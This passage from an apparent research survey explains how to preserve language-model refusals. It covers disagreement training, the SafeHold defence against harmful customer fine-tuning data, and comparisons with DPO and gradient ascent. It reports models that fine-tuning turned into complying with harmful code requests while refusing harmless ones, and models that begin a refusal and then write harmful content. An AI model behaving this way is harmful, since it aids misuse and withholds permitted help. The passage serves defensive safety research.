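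Training the model only to disagree with bad traits gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. Merzouk and colleagues compared versions at the point where each complied with at most 5% of direct harmful requests. This version scored about 19% higher on a short test of general knowledge than any other, including those also trained to agree with good traits. The researchers had not expected this, and they suggest that disagreement suppresses one narrow direction in the model's internal activity, while agreement constrains many directions that the model also needs for other tasks. They stress that this is "an interpretation, not a result".

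In one control, models were trained with the replies reversed, so that they agreed with bad traits and disagreed with good ones. These models could also reach low compliance, but with a severe loss of ability. Low compliance alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become safer, since a badly damaged model also does little harm.

### Keeping refusals while training on harmful answers

Sometimes developers can't choose the training data. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may receive a dataset full of harmful answers. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, propose a defence called SafeHold for this situation. It gives the harmful answers no negative sign, so the model still learns to predict them. Each update also includes eight harmful requests chosen by the company, with two additional goals:

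- The probabilities for the first word of the reply should stay close to those of the original model.
- The model should give a complete refusal, using a fixed text of two sentences.

The second goal is necessary because a model can start to refuse and then comply. Tian and colleagues examined 32 requests to which one fine-tuned model was at least 90% likely to begin its response with a refusal. For 22 of them, the model went on to write harmful content.

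In the main experiments, they trained five models on 300 general harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on requests for malicious code. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Complied with harmful code requests | Refused harmless requests | Solved programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful data, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| Harmful data with SafeHold | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

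The undefended models are a poor baseline because they behaved oddly, complying with nearly every harmful request but refusing most harmless ones. The original models are a more useful comparison, and SafeHold more than halved their compliance with harmful requests without making them less helpful or worse at programming. The results show that a few refusals can outweigh the harmful answers. But we can't conclude that the harmful answers contributed anything to safety, because the original models never received the eight refusals.

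Those refusals carried over to the code benchmarks, which shared no requests with the training data. However, the eight training requests came from a general list, and if any concerned hacking, the harm in the tests was not entirely new. Average compliance was also sensitive to the balance between the goals. Halving the weight on the complete refusal raised it from 23% to about 49%, and doubling the weight raised it to about 38%. Future customers' data might need a different balance.

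### What the bad examples are compared with

Pairing a bad example with a matched good one lets the harmless features they share cancel out, as they did for "thus". This works best when the two examples have the same subject and style but clearly differ in harmfulness. An accepted refusal and a rejected harmful answer make a better pair than two refusals, which are so alike that their few differences may have nothing to do with safety.

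Using a reference model instead of a good example assumes that the original model already behaves well enough. The reference can limit how far training moves the model, but it doesn't show which unfamiliar answers are safe. DPO used a frozen copy of the original model, and refusals still collapsed. In SafeHold, keeping the model's first word close to the original's without training on refusals left average compliance at 72%. Gradient ascent uses neither a good example nor a reference model, and it either destroyed the model's fluency or barely reduced harm.

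None of these methods infers what the people who wrote the bad text wanted. Like the offline methods, they can treat a harmless feature of the text as the harmful one. Liu and colleagues note that automatic classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities, so a model could appear less toxic just by avoiding any mention of them.

The methods also need a good alternative to the bad answer. If the request is to build malware, a stock refusal is enough, and writing one doesn't require knowing why someone else complied. But a request for a login page calls for working, secure code, which has to come from the training data or the model's existing knowledge.
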